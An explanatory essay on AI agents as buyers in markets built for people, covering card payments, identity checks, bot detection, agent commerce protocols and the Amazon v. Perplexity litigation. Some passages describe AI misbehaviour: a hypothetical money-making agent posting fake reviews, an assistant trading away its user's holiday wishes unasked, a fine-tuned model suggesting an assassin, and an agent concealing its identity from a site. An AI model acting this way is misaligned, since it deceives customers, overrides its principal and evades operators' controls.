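# AI agents as a new kind of economic actor, and what markets built for people and companies would have to change

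## What an ordinary online purchase assumes about the buyer

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes a goal from someone, then plans and carries out actions such as searching, bargaining or buying, with little step-by-step direction. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, give the example of a system that tracks the level of a household's gas tank, finds the cheapest propane supplier and arranges a refill. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, quote a much looser instruction to make $1 million on a retail platform in a few months, starting from $100,000. To do that, an agent would have to deal with suppliers, customers and other strangers.

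The payment systems, identity checks, contract law and market rules that such an agent has to use were designed before it existed, for people or companies run by people. Purchases through agents are still rare. Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent & control*, published in May 2026, puts them at about 0.4% of online commerce worldwide by volume and 0.2% by value, and reports that a person still usually approves the payment.

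An agent's principal is the person or company it acts for, and its provider is the company that builds or runs it. When a shopper asks a chat assistant to order a kettle, the shopper is the principal and the firm behind the assistant is the provider. Both are legal persons, meaning people or organisations that can legally own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The agent is not a legal person, so it always buys on somebody else's behalf.

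Authentication means proving who or what is making a request. Authorization means deciding what an identified party may do. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino (2025), in *Beyond the Sum*, a paper on the obstacles that AI agents meet in digital markets, boil the two down to "Who are you?" and "What are you allowed to do?" A password at a bank's website answers the first question. A daily transfer limit answers part of the second, and the bank applies it however sure it is of the customer's identity. For a human shopper the distinction rarely matters, because someone who logs in to their own account may generally spend their own money. An agent can hold a correct password although nobody has settled what it may do with it. (The card industry also uses "authorization" in a narrower sense, for a bank's yes or no to a single purchase.)

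### The parties to a card payment

A card payment has five main parties. The buyer is the cardholder. The issuing bank provides the card and, if it is a credit card, lends the money. The seller has its own bank, called the acquiring bank. A card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, connects the two banks. Payment processors, such as PayPal and Square, carry the data. American Express and Discover work differently, since each acts as the network and as both banks. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Card Swipe Fees and Routing Restrictions* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress, reports 51.1 billion credit card payments in 2021, worth $4.88 trillion.

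### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a woman wants a desk lamp and has about $100 to spend. To find a seller, she types a few words into a search engine, looks at some product pages and perhaps asks a friend. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino point out that sellers design these pages for human readers, using pictures and emotional appeals to persuade them and spreading information over several screens to avoid overwhelming them. Sellers assume that the buyer has eyes, limited attention and a human reading speed. This is the mildest assumption in the process, because an agent can get by without meeting it. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, could already use a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling, and Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino call the existing channels inefficient for agents rather than closed to them.

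Next she opens an account with an email address, a password and her contact details. The shop expects her to come back as the same customer, and her order history, saved address and good standing all depend on that one lasting identity. The shop may also send a code to her phone, which assumes that the buyer is a person with a phone.

US government guidance on digital identity is unusually explicit that the user logging in is a human being. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the guidelines that federal agencies follow when they identify users online. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues, 2025) uses "person" for natural persons only, and does not explicitly address authentication between machines or access by software acting on someone's behalf. NIST's *Glossary* defines a login as a session between a person and a system, and a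 natural person as "a real-life human being, not synthetic or artificial". Shops don't have to follow the guidelines, which are voluntary outside government, but the checks they describe are the familiar ones.

Those checks rely on three kinds of proof: something the user knows, such as a password; something the user has, such as a phone; and something the user is, such as a fingerprint. Software can store a password, but it has no fingerprint, and it can read a code sent to the phone only if somebody gives it access to the messages. In GovCIO Media's *NIST Releases Overhauled Digital Identity Guidelines to Combat Modern Threats*, Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote the guidelines, says that combining several kinds of proof is vastly different for a machine than for a person. Some logins also require the user to press a physical button. NIST explains the button as a defence against malware that logs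 in from the user's own device without the user's knowledge, but it also stops software acting with the user's permission.

The shop, or the processor behind it, also runs a bot check. The best known is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Other checks work out of sight, by recognising a browser from its settings or analysing the visitor's behaviour. According to Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, payment services typically accept about 100 requests a minute, and fraud filters flag a quick run of payments or activity from several network addresses at once. All of this assumes a buyer who acts at human speed from one place.

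Online payment systems resist automation mostly when a new customer opens an account and pays for the first time. Once a card is stored, a seller can charge it every month for a subscription without the buyer present. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino describe such subscriptions in their own paper, so their conclusion that designers deliberately built payment systems to keep automation out is too strong as a general description. They also grant that there is a good reason for the resistance, since most of the software that used to try to open accounts or make payments was hostile.

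The buyer then enters her card details. The firm that issued the card has already checked her identity, because financial firms must by law establish who their customers are. For these know-your-customer checks, firms commonly ask for a government identity document, a physical address and a phone number. The card number has 13 to 19 digits, and the first six to eight identify the bank that the seller's system needs to contact. The checkout page replaces the number with a code, so the shop can charge the card again without storing the real number. The buyer then clicks "buy".

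Mastercard describes the tap of a card, the PIN and the click as signals of intent, from which every party can tell what the buyer approved, when, and who the buyer was. On this account, the payment system assumes that a purchase has a clear beginning and end, that valid card details and normal behaviour together indicate a legitimate buyer, and that a human is either present or has already approved the specific payment. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a proposed standard for purchases by agents, likewise starts from the premise that authentication, authorization and liability in existing payments all rest on a human using a trusted website or app. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) also traces the security of online shopping to direct human consent at the point of sale.

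Mastercard and the designers of AP2 are promoting new systems, so they have some reason to stress the faults of the old one. Davidovic and Tourpe, who have no product to sell, find the same dependence in the law. They write that most payment regimes require a payment order to be traceable to an instruction from the account holder or from a legally recognised agent, in the older sense of someone with legal authority to act for another. A subscription easily meets this requirement because the customer agreed to the seller and the terms beforehand. An instruction to buy a good lamp whenever one drops below $100 is harder to fit because it leaves the seller, the exact price and the date open.

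After the buyer clicks, the request for approval travels from the checkout page to the processor, then to the seller's bank, the card network and finally the issuing bank. The issuing bank checks the account, the available money or credit, and any signs of fraud, then decides whether the sale goes through. Neural networks have scored fraud risk at this stage since the 1990s, according to Davidovic and Tourpe, while people continued to start the payments. The bank can establish that the card is valid and that the purchase resembles the customer's earlier ones. It does not check whether the lamp in the basket is the one she had in mind, a check nobody needs when she picks the lamp herself.

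After a purchase is approved, the banks exchange the details of the transaction (clearing), and the issuing bank then sends the money to the seller's bank (settlement). Clearing and settlement together usually take one to three business days, according to the Congressional Research Service. The seller often gets the money sooner because its bank advances it, minus a fee that is typically 1% to 3%. If the seller's bank expects many disputes, it keeps part of the money in reserve.

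The buyer has paid nothing yet, because her bank will bill her at the end of the month. A $100 purchase therefore involves two short loans, one from the seller's bank to the seller and one from the buyer's bank to the buyer. Part of the seller's fee compensates the buyer's bank for the risk that cardholders fail to pay. Lending on these terms makes sense only if the borrower will still exist when the bill arrives and owns something a court could order her to hand over.

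If the lamp never comes, she can complain to her bank. The bank investigates, and if it sides with her, it takes the money back from the seller's bank, which then charges the seller. This reversal is called a chargeback, and it relies on the cardholder knowing what she ordered and what arrived. When an agent shops for her unsupervised, she is less sure what she ordered.

### Sam sets up a business

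A shopper goes through these checks once per shop. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, of the company Fewsats, use an invented entrepreneur named Sam to show how the checks add up for anyone who needs many services at once. Sam works at an online retailer and builds a dashboard that shows how promotions affect customers' long-term spending, which the retailer's existing reports do not show. The sales team likes it, and after he presents it at a conference, several other companies ask about it. He decides to sell it as an online service.

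A founder setting up an online business starts with a web address. He searches a registrar's site for an available name, then creates an account with his email address, a password and his contact details. He enters his credit card and confirms his identity with a code from his phone. He then compares cloud computing companies by reading their websites, signs up with one, gives his business and payment details again, and clicks through menus to set up servers and databases. He designs a home page in a visual editor and follows a tutorial to paste in tracking codes. Some of these services have an interface that lets programs use them directly, but he can access it only after filling in a web form and verifying his identity by hand. He still needs tools to monitor the system, send email and collect his customers' payments.

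An agent given the same task could probably do the technical work, since it can read documentation and write the code that configures a server, but the sign-ups would hold it back. It could get past many of them by using Sam's browser, password and card while Sam reads out the codes from his phone. The registrar's records would then show a purchase by Sam, and nobody reading them later could tell that software had made the choices.

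The story is an illustration from January 2025 and includes no count of how many services impose which checks. Still, software services would probably present the fewest obstacles to a software buyer, so the amount of work Sam has to do by hand suggests that agents would face at least as many obstacles in other trades.

### How companies fit in

Companies have no bodies either, but the law enables them to buy things. A company that registers with a state acquires an official name under which it can sue and be sued. Hadfield and Koh regard this as a precondition of trade, because neither side would readily sign a contract that no court could enforce against the other. A company also owns property in its own right, so a seller who wins a judgment against it has something to collect.

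A company buys online through its human officers and employees, one of whom types the password, answers the phone and approves the payment. Identity rules reflect this. NIST lists organisations, devices and software among the possible meanings of "subject", the party whose identity is in question, but limits the word to natural persons in its guidelines. When a company uses a system built on these guidelines, the system therefore identifies a particular employee.

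Hadfield and Koh describe even human legal identity as something states created once trade and cities brought strangers together. The Qin state in China imposed surnames in the fourth century BCE, partly to tax people. In ancient Athens, only registered citizens could own land or go to court over a contract. AI agents have no comparable register, and no property of their own for a court to seize.

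| What the system assumes about the buyer | Parts of the system that rely on it |
|---|---|
| Reads and chooses as a person does | Search results, product pages, advertising |
| Has one lasting identity | Customer accounts, know-your-customer checks, monthly billing |
| Has a body and a phone | Bot checks, fingerprints, one-time codes |
| Acts at human speed | Request limits, fraud filters |
| Decides at the moment of payment | The click on "buy", the issuing bank's approval, disputes |
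| Owns assets that a court can reach | Credit from the issuing bank, enforcement of contracts |

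## In what sense an AI agent would be a new economic actor

Some researchers see AI agents as new participants in markets, alongside people and companies, and argue that existing infrastructure holds them back. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, who make this case most directly, define a market participant as any entity that can process information, make decisions and act on economic principles such as supply and demand. In their view, agents now qualify because the language models inside them can write and run code. An agent asked to analyse market data could find a data service, read its documentation, write a program to collect the data, and rewrite that program when the service changes. They argue that the agent mainly lacks an identity, an account and a way to pay.

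*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper mostly about separate markets for agents, also describes today's economic infrastructure as "designed solely for individual and corporate human users". It cites Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino for this, so it is not independent support for their argument. "Solely" is also too strong, as card subscriptions show.

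Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino had a commercial interest in the argument. Their company, Fewsats, which Montes Sanabria founded, sold payment software for AI agents, so it stood to gain if customers believed that ordinary payment systems shut agents out. According to *Sapiom Acquires Fewsats to Accelerate the Execution Engine for AI* (Zerbib, 2026), a single connection to Fewsats gave an agent access to bank transfers, cards and stablecoins (digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar). Zerbib runs Sapiom, which helps agents buy online services and announced in June 2026 that it was acquiring Fewsats.

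Fewsats's product documentation includes a small demonstration from December 2024. A programmer gave one of Anthropic's Claude models a single offer, one credit for one cent, and asked it to pay the cheapest offer. The model filled in the payment request, and the account balance fell from 5,963 cents to 5,962. A sample account on the same page has a Visa card on file and belongs to Pol Alvarez Vecino, the paper's co-author. Software made the payment, but with a person's money and on a person's account. Whether that makes the software an actor depends on how "actor" is defined.

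### A loose test and a strict one

Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino's definition is loose enough to cover both an AI agent and a short program that buys a share whenever the price falls by 5%, since the program takes in prices, makes a choice and trades. By this definition, AI agents are economic actors but hardly a new kind.

National statisticians use a much stricter test. The international standard for measuring economies is the *System of National Accounts 2025*, which the UN Economic and Social Council adopted in June 2025. A draft chapter, the United Nations' *Residence, institutional units and sectors*, defines the basic unit of an economy as an entity that can own assets in its own right, take on debts, make economic decisions for which it is legally accountable, and have a meaningful set of accounts. An AI agent fails on ownership, debt and legal accountability because it is not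 a legal person.

Statisticians instead treat AI as something a unit owns, so in the national accounts a company's AI purchasing agent is an asset, like its delivery vans. The IMF's *Digitalisation*, a draft of another chapter, groups artificial intelligence with software as a form of intellectual property. Strassner's *AI, Data and the Update of the System of National Accounts* describes a recommendation to show AI separately under computer software, so that countries can distinguish it from other software if they want to.

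But that classification doesn't show who makes the decisions. Under the same standard, a household is one unit because its members pool their income and own many things jointly. A teenager who does the family's grocery shopping is therefore not a unit either, although she chooses the groceries. A corporation is a unit, even though its shareholders ultimately control it.

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) makes the most ambitious version of the claim. Xu wants agents to become "economic peers" of humans, with their own identities and their own funds on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that no single company runs. Xu argues that agents remain tools as long as they depend on human intermediaries, and accepts that today's agents are tools by that standard. The example of the corporation weakens this argument, because people don't consider a company a tool even though it depends on human intermediaries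 for everything it does.

AI agents own nothing, but people still disagree about whether these agents make decisions that others in a market have to take into account, and whether they make them in a way that older software did not.

### Which differences are new

Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino sort the differences between agents and people into two groups. One group covers speed, the amount of information an agent can handle, round-the-clock operation and the ability to take part in many deals at once. These are differences of degree, and they are not new to markets. Tomašev and colleagues point to high-frequency trading, in which programs far simpler than AI agents buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. Such differences can still do great harm. Hadfield and Koh note that automated trading probably worsened the "Flash Crash" of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.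 But the firms running the programs still owned the trades.

The other group holds five traits that, according to Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, set agents completely apart from humans. Two seem to be weak distinctions: consistent performance, which a vending machine also has, and the ability to shift computing power from one agent to another, which resembles a company moving staff and money between projects. Exact copying, instant creation and deletion, and shared learning are more serious, because each conflicts with an assumption about buyers that is built into markets. Hadfield and Koh's work suggests another such trait, which concerns an agent's goals.

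An AI agent can be copied exactly, but a shop's customer record describes one buyer with one history. If someone makes a thousand copies of an agent with a good record, every copy has an equal claim to that record, even if the copies now serve different principals. Tomašev and colleagues also warn of "Sybil attacks", in which one person creates many fake participants to claim more than a fair share of a resource.

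Copying also undermines the assumption that buyers make separate mistakes. When ten thousand people misjudge the value of a lamp, some pay too much and others walk away, so the errors roughly cancel out. Hadfield and Koh explain that prices can still reflect what people want when agents choose for them, if each buyer is small relative to the market and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Copies of one agent would tend to make the same mistake at the same time.

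**Instant creation and deletion.** Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino imagine agents being created and deleted thousands of times a second, too fast even for automated systems that issue security certificates within minutes. They give no example of a market where this happens, but much slower turnover also causes problems. Suppose an agent starts a sub-agent, another agent that does part of its task, and shuts it down a minute later. The sub-agent has no order history for a seller to check, and it will be gone when the bill arrives or somebody asks why it bought the wrong lamp. Credit and customer accounts both depend on the buyer still being there later. If the records name the principal, the bank can still send her the bill, so the difficulty arises mainly for systems that treat the agent itself as the customer.

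**Shared learning.** A human buyer usually knows only what one person has had time to find out, but agents with a common memory could each know what all of them have found out. If one discovers that a certain kettle breaks within a week, the others could stop buying it the same day. Human shoppers share such findings more slowly, through online reviews. A seller who finds wording that misleads one agent may also be able to mislead all its copies. Agents share only what their providers arrange for them to share, and rival providers have little reason to pool what their agents learn, so Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino overstate the sharing when they call it perfect.

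Hadfield and Koh conclude that although AI agents pursue objectives, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, then adjust it, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or that fit a set of written principles. Hadfield and Koh compare this to writing a contract, which also cannot cover every situation in advance. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code. The model then also suggested hiring an assassin to a user who was having trouble with a spouse, which the version without that training did not do.

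When an AI agent buys a lamp, the choice reflects its principal's instruction, the provider's training and any unintended effects of that training, so the purchase does not reliably show what the buyer wants. Employers cannot read their employees' minds, but they know roughly how wages and the threat of dismissal affect people. By contrast, *How to Count AIs* (2026) starts from the premise that principals cannot predict how their agents will pursue their goals, and argues that the agents themselves should therefore be held accountable.

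An AI agent's goals are also the feature most likely to be new in software. Companies could already copy a rule-based trading program, start and stop it at will, and let several copies read the same data, but its programmers could determine its goal by reading the rules. An AI agent's instructions are often vague, and the provider cannot determine the rest of its goals by looking inside the model.

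### The argument that agents are still tools

Software has traded for decades without anyone giving it a new status. Financial regulators instead require firms to report its role in trades. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), of which the UK keeps its own version, an investment firm that reports a trade must identify the person or computer algorithm that made the investment decision, and the one that chose how to carry out the order. If a person and an algorithm were both involved in carrying it out, the firm decides which was primarily responsible, using criteria it has set beforehand. The FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, from the rulebook of Britain's financial regulator, limits the duty to investment decisions that the firm makes for itself or for clients who have given it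 discretion over their money. The European Union's *RTS on record keeping* (2025) imposed a similar duty on companies that trade crypto-assets.

These rules support the sceptics on legal status, because the algorithm gets an identifier but the firm files the report. They give less support to the idea that software merely carries out human decisions. The Commission justified the rule by saying that algorithms "make investment decisions" and "may be responsible for market abuse". Regulators investigating a suspicious trade needed more than the firm's name, even with the simpler programs of ten years ago.

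Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, applies the same approach to AI agents. A research agent may decide that it needs another dataset, or a treasury agent may decide that it needs cash on hand. Gong argues that the demand still ultimately comes from a person or institution, and therefore distinguishes the legal principal, who remains responsible, from the "operational actor", the software that carries out the transaction. The infrastructure has to recognise the operational actor without treating it as a legal person.

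A bank today checks whether an account had permission to make a payment. Gong points out that one account may host several agents with different powers, and that one agent may work for several principals, so the account no longer shows who acted. Payment records would therefore also have to show which agent acted, on what instruction, and with which tools.

Gong also explains why trading algorithms are an imperfect precedent. A trading algorithm usually works inside one firm, on a particular market and with a particular strategy, and brokers and exchanges stand between it and other traders. An agent might buy data from one service, pay another to analyse it and pay a third to carry out a trade. Gong's definition does not depend on intelligence, so it may include a simple script that can move money, but it excludes even a sophisticated chatbot if it cannot create any obligation.

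The point about demand is correct. Tracing demand back to its origin shows who benefits and who should pay, but it can leave the actual choice unexplained. A supermarket chain buys apples because its customers want apples and its shareholders want profits. To explain why it bought them from one orchard and not another, we still have to look at the chain's buyers.

There is some evidence that agents will trade without being told to. In the simulations of *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents had limited resources, needed energy to keep operating and could improve their prospects by producing things. Without any economic instructions, they produced, exchanged resources, supported one another for a time and negotiated over access to opportunities. But the researchers had built the scarcity and the need for energy into the environment. The experiments show that agents can work out that trade is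 useful, but not that they want anything of their own. Xu talks of agents as peers but also says that machines have no drive to survive or prosper and that somebody else must set their goals.

### Three agents and who decides

The word "tool" fits some agents much better than others. The table below compares a shopping assistant that asks before paying, a purchasing agent with a budget, and an agent told to make $1 million.

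| Decision | Assistant that asks first | Agent with a budget | Agent told to make $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the spending is for | Principal | Principal | Principal sets the profit target, agent sets the rest |
| Which sellers to consider | Agent | Principal approves a list | Agent |
| Whether to make this purchase | Principal | Agent | Agent |
| How much it may spend | Principal | Principal | Principal, through the starting sum |
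| Who owns what it buys | Principal | Principal | Principal |

Tomašev and colleagues imagine two personal assistants that try to book the same holiday accommodation, one for a user who wants to be near the beach and the other for a user who wants good public transport. Suppose the first assistant finds five hotels, shows them to its user and waits for her to choose. She still decides what to buy, so we can fully explain the payment by treating the assistant as a tool. The assistant does decide which hotels she sees, which can matter a great deal to the hotels, but search engines have had the same influence for years.

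In Tomašev and colleagues' own version, the assistant can also give up some of what its user wanted from the holiday in exchange for a payment in a virtual currency, which it later spends on something else she has asked for. If it does this without asking, it has decided how much her holiday is worth compared with her other wishes, a comparison she never approved and may not know it made.

Gong gives the example of an agent that monitors risk for a financial firm. When the agent detects that the value of some collateral has become unstable, it requests a live price feed from an approved supplier, checks that the fee is below its spending cap, pays in stablecoins and attaches the receipt to its risk report.

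Whether the agent is a tool depends on which of two kinds of instruction the firm gave it. The firm might have told it to buy this feed whenever the collateral's price moves by more than 5% in an hour. Anyone who knew the rule and watched the price could then predict the purchase. In that case, the firm made the decision when it wrote the rule, and the agent carried it out, as ordinary purchasing software does when it reorders printer paper.

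Alternatively, the firm might have told the agent to buy whatever data it needs to assess the risk, for up to $50 a day. In that case, calling the agent a tool no longer explains who decided what. If an auditor asks why the firm bought that feed that morning, a manager can show that the seller was on the approved list and the price was under the cap. But many other purchases would have passed the same checks, as would buying nothing. The firm bought this feed because of how the agent interpreted the situation.

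The instruction now only sets limits on the purchase instead of determining it. This change doesn't depend on the sum of money or the sophistication of the model. Gong draws a similar distinction when discussing controls. The system that holds the money can enforce a spending cap or a list of approved sellers, but someone or something still has to judge whether an allowed seller is suitable.

Many firms may be close to this line already. Gong cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which UK financial firms reported that 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, though only a small share were fully autonomous. The survey covers all kinds of AI, so it doesn't show how many of these systems could spend money.

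Hadfield and Koh consider an AI agent told to make $1 million, an instruction that the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman proposed in 2023. The principal supplies $100,000, and the agent has to choose a product, find suppliers, set prices and write advertisements. Suppose it chooses to sell kettles, sales are slow, and in the second month it starts posting fake customer reviews. The principal didn't ask for kettles or fake reviews, and the provider didn't choose them.

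The principal owns the profits, so one can still say that the principal sold kettles with the help of a tool. But that explains almost nothing about how the business came to sell kettles or to deceive its customers. One can't tell from the reviews whether the agent took its target too literally or picked up a tendency to deceive in training. Hadfield and Koh also see a legal difficulty. A principal is ordinarily liable for what an agent does within its actual or apparent authority, and it is hard to say where that authority ends when the only instruction is to make money.

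Even this agent is trying to make a million for somebody else. Gong's claim that all demand comes from people or institutions would be in serious doubt only under an arrangement like the one Xu proposes, where agents earn cryptocurrency and spend it on their own computing power and electricity. When an agent acts for a principal, a seller needs to know both who will pay and which piece of software made the choice, whereas a human shopper usually does both.

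## Reaching sellers: web pages made for people and blocks on bots

Before an agent can buy anything, it has to find a seller and get the seller's computers to respond. It can operate the seller's web pages as a person would, or it can use an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that a company publishes so that other software can use its service directly.

The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an optional agent called the Assistant that works through web pages. Suppose a user asks the Assistant to find a desk lamp on Amazon. According to an appeals court quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Other agents read the code behind the page instead of screenshots, but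 they also alternate between reading the page and clicking.

An agent can use web pages made for people at almost any shop, because the shop doesn't have to change anything. But this is slow because a model has to interpret every new screen, and a redesigned menu can confuse the agent. The agent can also request only what the page has a field for. A caterer's site, for example, may offer only a contact form because the staff handle unusual requests by phone. An agent planning a dinner for forty guests, six with allergies, could then only submit the form and wait for a reply.

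An API is faster and more exact, and one request can return the price, stock and delivery date in a fixed format. But the agent must first learn that the service exists. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino observe that people find online services through conferences, browsing and recommendations. The company also usually requires a key, and getting one means signing up by hand, as Sam had to. Every company designs its own commands, so an agent has to learn a new set for each shop. Many shops have no API that lets outsiders place orders.

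### How sites detect bots

Site operators look for bots mainly to stop attackers, who use software to try stolen passwords on thousands of accounts, test stolen card numbers with small purchases, and buy up scarce goods for resale. Operators cannot see who is sending a request, so they have to guess from the requests themselves.

The CAPTCHA, the crudest check, relies on software being unable to read distorted letters or pick out photographs with traffic lights, but AI models have become good at both. Some agents still hand the puzzle to their users, as OpenAI's Operator did. The user then has to stay near the screen, which defeats much of the purpose of using an agent.

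In browser fingerprinting, a script on the page collects details such as the screen size, time zone, installed fonts and the way the graphics hardware draws a test image. The combination is often distinctive enough to identify a returning browser. The details can also show that a browser is automated, since common automation tools switch on a setting that the page can read. But an agent that works inside its user's own browser has the same fingerprint as the user.

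Other checks are based on behaviour. People move a mouse in uneven curves and pause to read, whereas software may jump straight to the button. Rate limits are simpler. The site counts the requests from one address or account and refuses any above a set number per minute. An agent that compares two hundred lamps for one shopper can easily hit a limit that the shop set to stop a rival from copying its catalogue.

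All these checks estimate whether the visitor is a person or software. They provide almost no information about whether the software has a customer's permission, which the shop would rather know. A customer's agent and a thief's program using a stolen password both log in successfully, move too smoothly and go straight to the checkout. If the shop tightens its checks to stop the thief, it also loses the customer, and loosening them lets the thief back in.

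Sites could ask agents to identify themselves. Every browser sends a line of text, the user-agent string, that gives its name and version. A site can also publish a file, robots.txt, that lists the software it wants to keep out. Both depend on honesty, because software can send a false name or ignore the file. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that in August 2025 Amazon added agents and crawlers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to its robots.txt file. Honest agents are the easiest to keep out this way, which gives providers a reason not to identify theirs. Cryptographically signed requests would make an agent's name hard to fake, but a shop could still block the agent.

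### Interfaces built for agents

Several companies have published standards that would spare agents both the web page and the separate API for every shop.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an agent connects to a service. The service lists its tools, with a name, a plain-language description and the required inputs for each. A lamp shop might offer one tool for searching its catalogue and another for checking stock. The agent's software fetches the list, the model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the service returns the result. MCP standardises the form of this exchange but not the tools themselves, so two shops can offer quite different tools under different names.

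Agent2Agent (A2A) applies when the shop has its own agent. Each agent publishes a "card" that describes its skills, its address and how to log in. Another agent can then send it a task and follow the progress. The task may take days, and either agent may ask the other questions along the way. For example, the caterer's agent could ask about the six allergies and reply with a menu. Neither agent has to reveal how it works internally.

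The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, defines what an order is, which the general-purpose standards MCP and A2A do not. A seller supplies a structured list of its products, with prices and stock. When a shopper picks a lamp in a chat, the agent opens a checkout session with the seller's system, which replies with the delivery options, tax and total. The agent changes the order if necessary and submits it with a payment credential, and the seller accepts or declines it. The seller stays responsible for delivery and returns.

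Google and Shopify, a company whose software runs many online shops, developed the Universal Commerce Protocol. It covers more of the purchase, including linking a customer's existing account and tracking the order afterwards. Each shop publishes a profile at a standard address on its website, which an agent reads to see which functions the shop supports. The agent and the shop can exchange data through ordinary web requests, MCP or A2A.

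| Standard | First published | What it standardises | Early support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | November 2024, by Anthropic | Finding and using a service's tools | OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted it in 2025 |
| Agent2Agent | April 2025, by Google | Describing agents and passing tasks between them | More than 50 partners at launch, including Salesforce, SAP and PayPal |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | September 2025, by OpenAI and Stripe | Product lists and checkout | US Etsy sellers, through ChatGPT |
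| Universal Commerce Protocol | January 2026, by Google with Shopify and others | Shop profiles, checkout, account linking and order tracking | Etsy, Target, Walmart and Wayfair helped to develop it |

A company's support for a standard doesn't show that many people buy through it. OpenAI built its protocol for the checkout inside ChatGPT, but in March 2026 it pulled back from that checkout and let sellers use their own. The standards also help only with sellers that want agents as customers.

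### Amazon v. Perplexity

According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon first complained in November 2024 about Perplexity's "Buy with Pro", a feature that let paying subscribers buy from Amazon through Prime accounts that Perplexity managed. By Amazon's account, Perplexity agreed to stop until the companies reached terms. Perplexity then released Comet, whose Assistant began shopping on Amazon through users' own accounts.

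On 31 October 2025 Amazon sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter accusing it of having "taken affirmative steps to conceal its agentic activities" and of violating Amazon's Conditions of Use (Amazon, 2025). Those conditions ban "data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools" (SiliconANGLE, *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods*, 2025). Perplexity had chosen not to send a user-agent string that would show when the Assistant was active. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) calls this choice central to the dispute, since such a string would have let Amazon block the Assistant.

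Amazon sued Perplexity in November. Perplexity called the legal threats bullying, while Amazon argued that a trespass with "code rather than a lockpick" is no less unlawful, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Amazon sued mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking law of 1986, and added a claim under a similar California law. To win the federal claim, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information by doing so, and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

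In March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It barred Comet's agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon and required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had collected. Search Engine Land quotes her finding of "strong evidence" that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Chesney in effect applied the distinction between authentication and authorization, because the password was correct but, in her view, the shopper alone could not decide who might use it.

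The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). When three judges heard the appeal in June, one of them, Eric Tung, suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to Stockopedia. Perplexity preferred the analogy of Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout.

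### What the appeals court decided

On 4 August 2026 the three judges vacated the injunction. Their opinion, by Judge Milan Smith, is based on the meaning of the word "access". The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and it defines "whoever" to cover people and companies. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the conclusion: "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person".

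The judges still had to decide whether the user or Perplexity had accessed Amazon. The Supreme Court had held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that to access a computer is to enter it, so they looked at which machine contacted Amazon. They relied on a brief from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the user's browser requests each page from Amazon, and the Assistant analyses what the browser has already displayed. Perplexity's servers exchange screenshots and instructions with the user's computer but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The judges concluded that the user accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

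Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an earlier Ninth Circuit case against a company that combined people's social media accounts. The judges replied that the case was mostly about authorization and dealt little with access. They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. They feared that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity get in. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one, although California defines access more broadly.

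The judges were also unconvinced that Amazon needed urgent protection. SCC Online reports that they considered its evidence of harm weak and thought shoppers would blame the Assistant for a worse experience because they had chosen to use it. The judges wrote that an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

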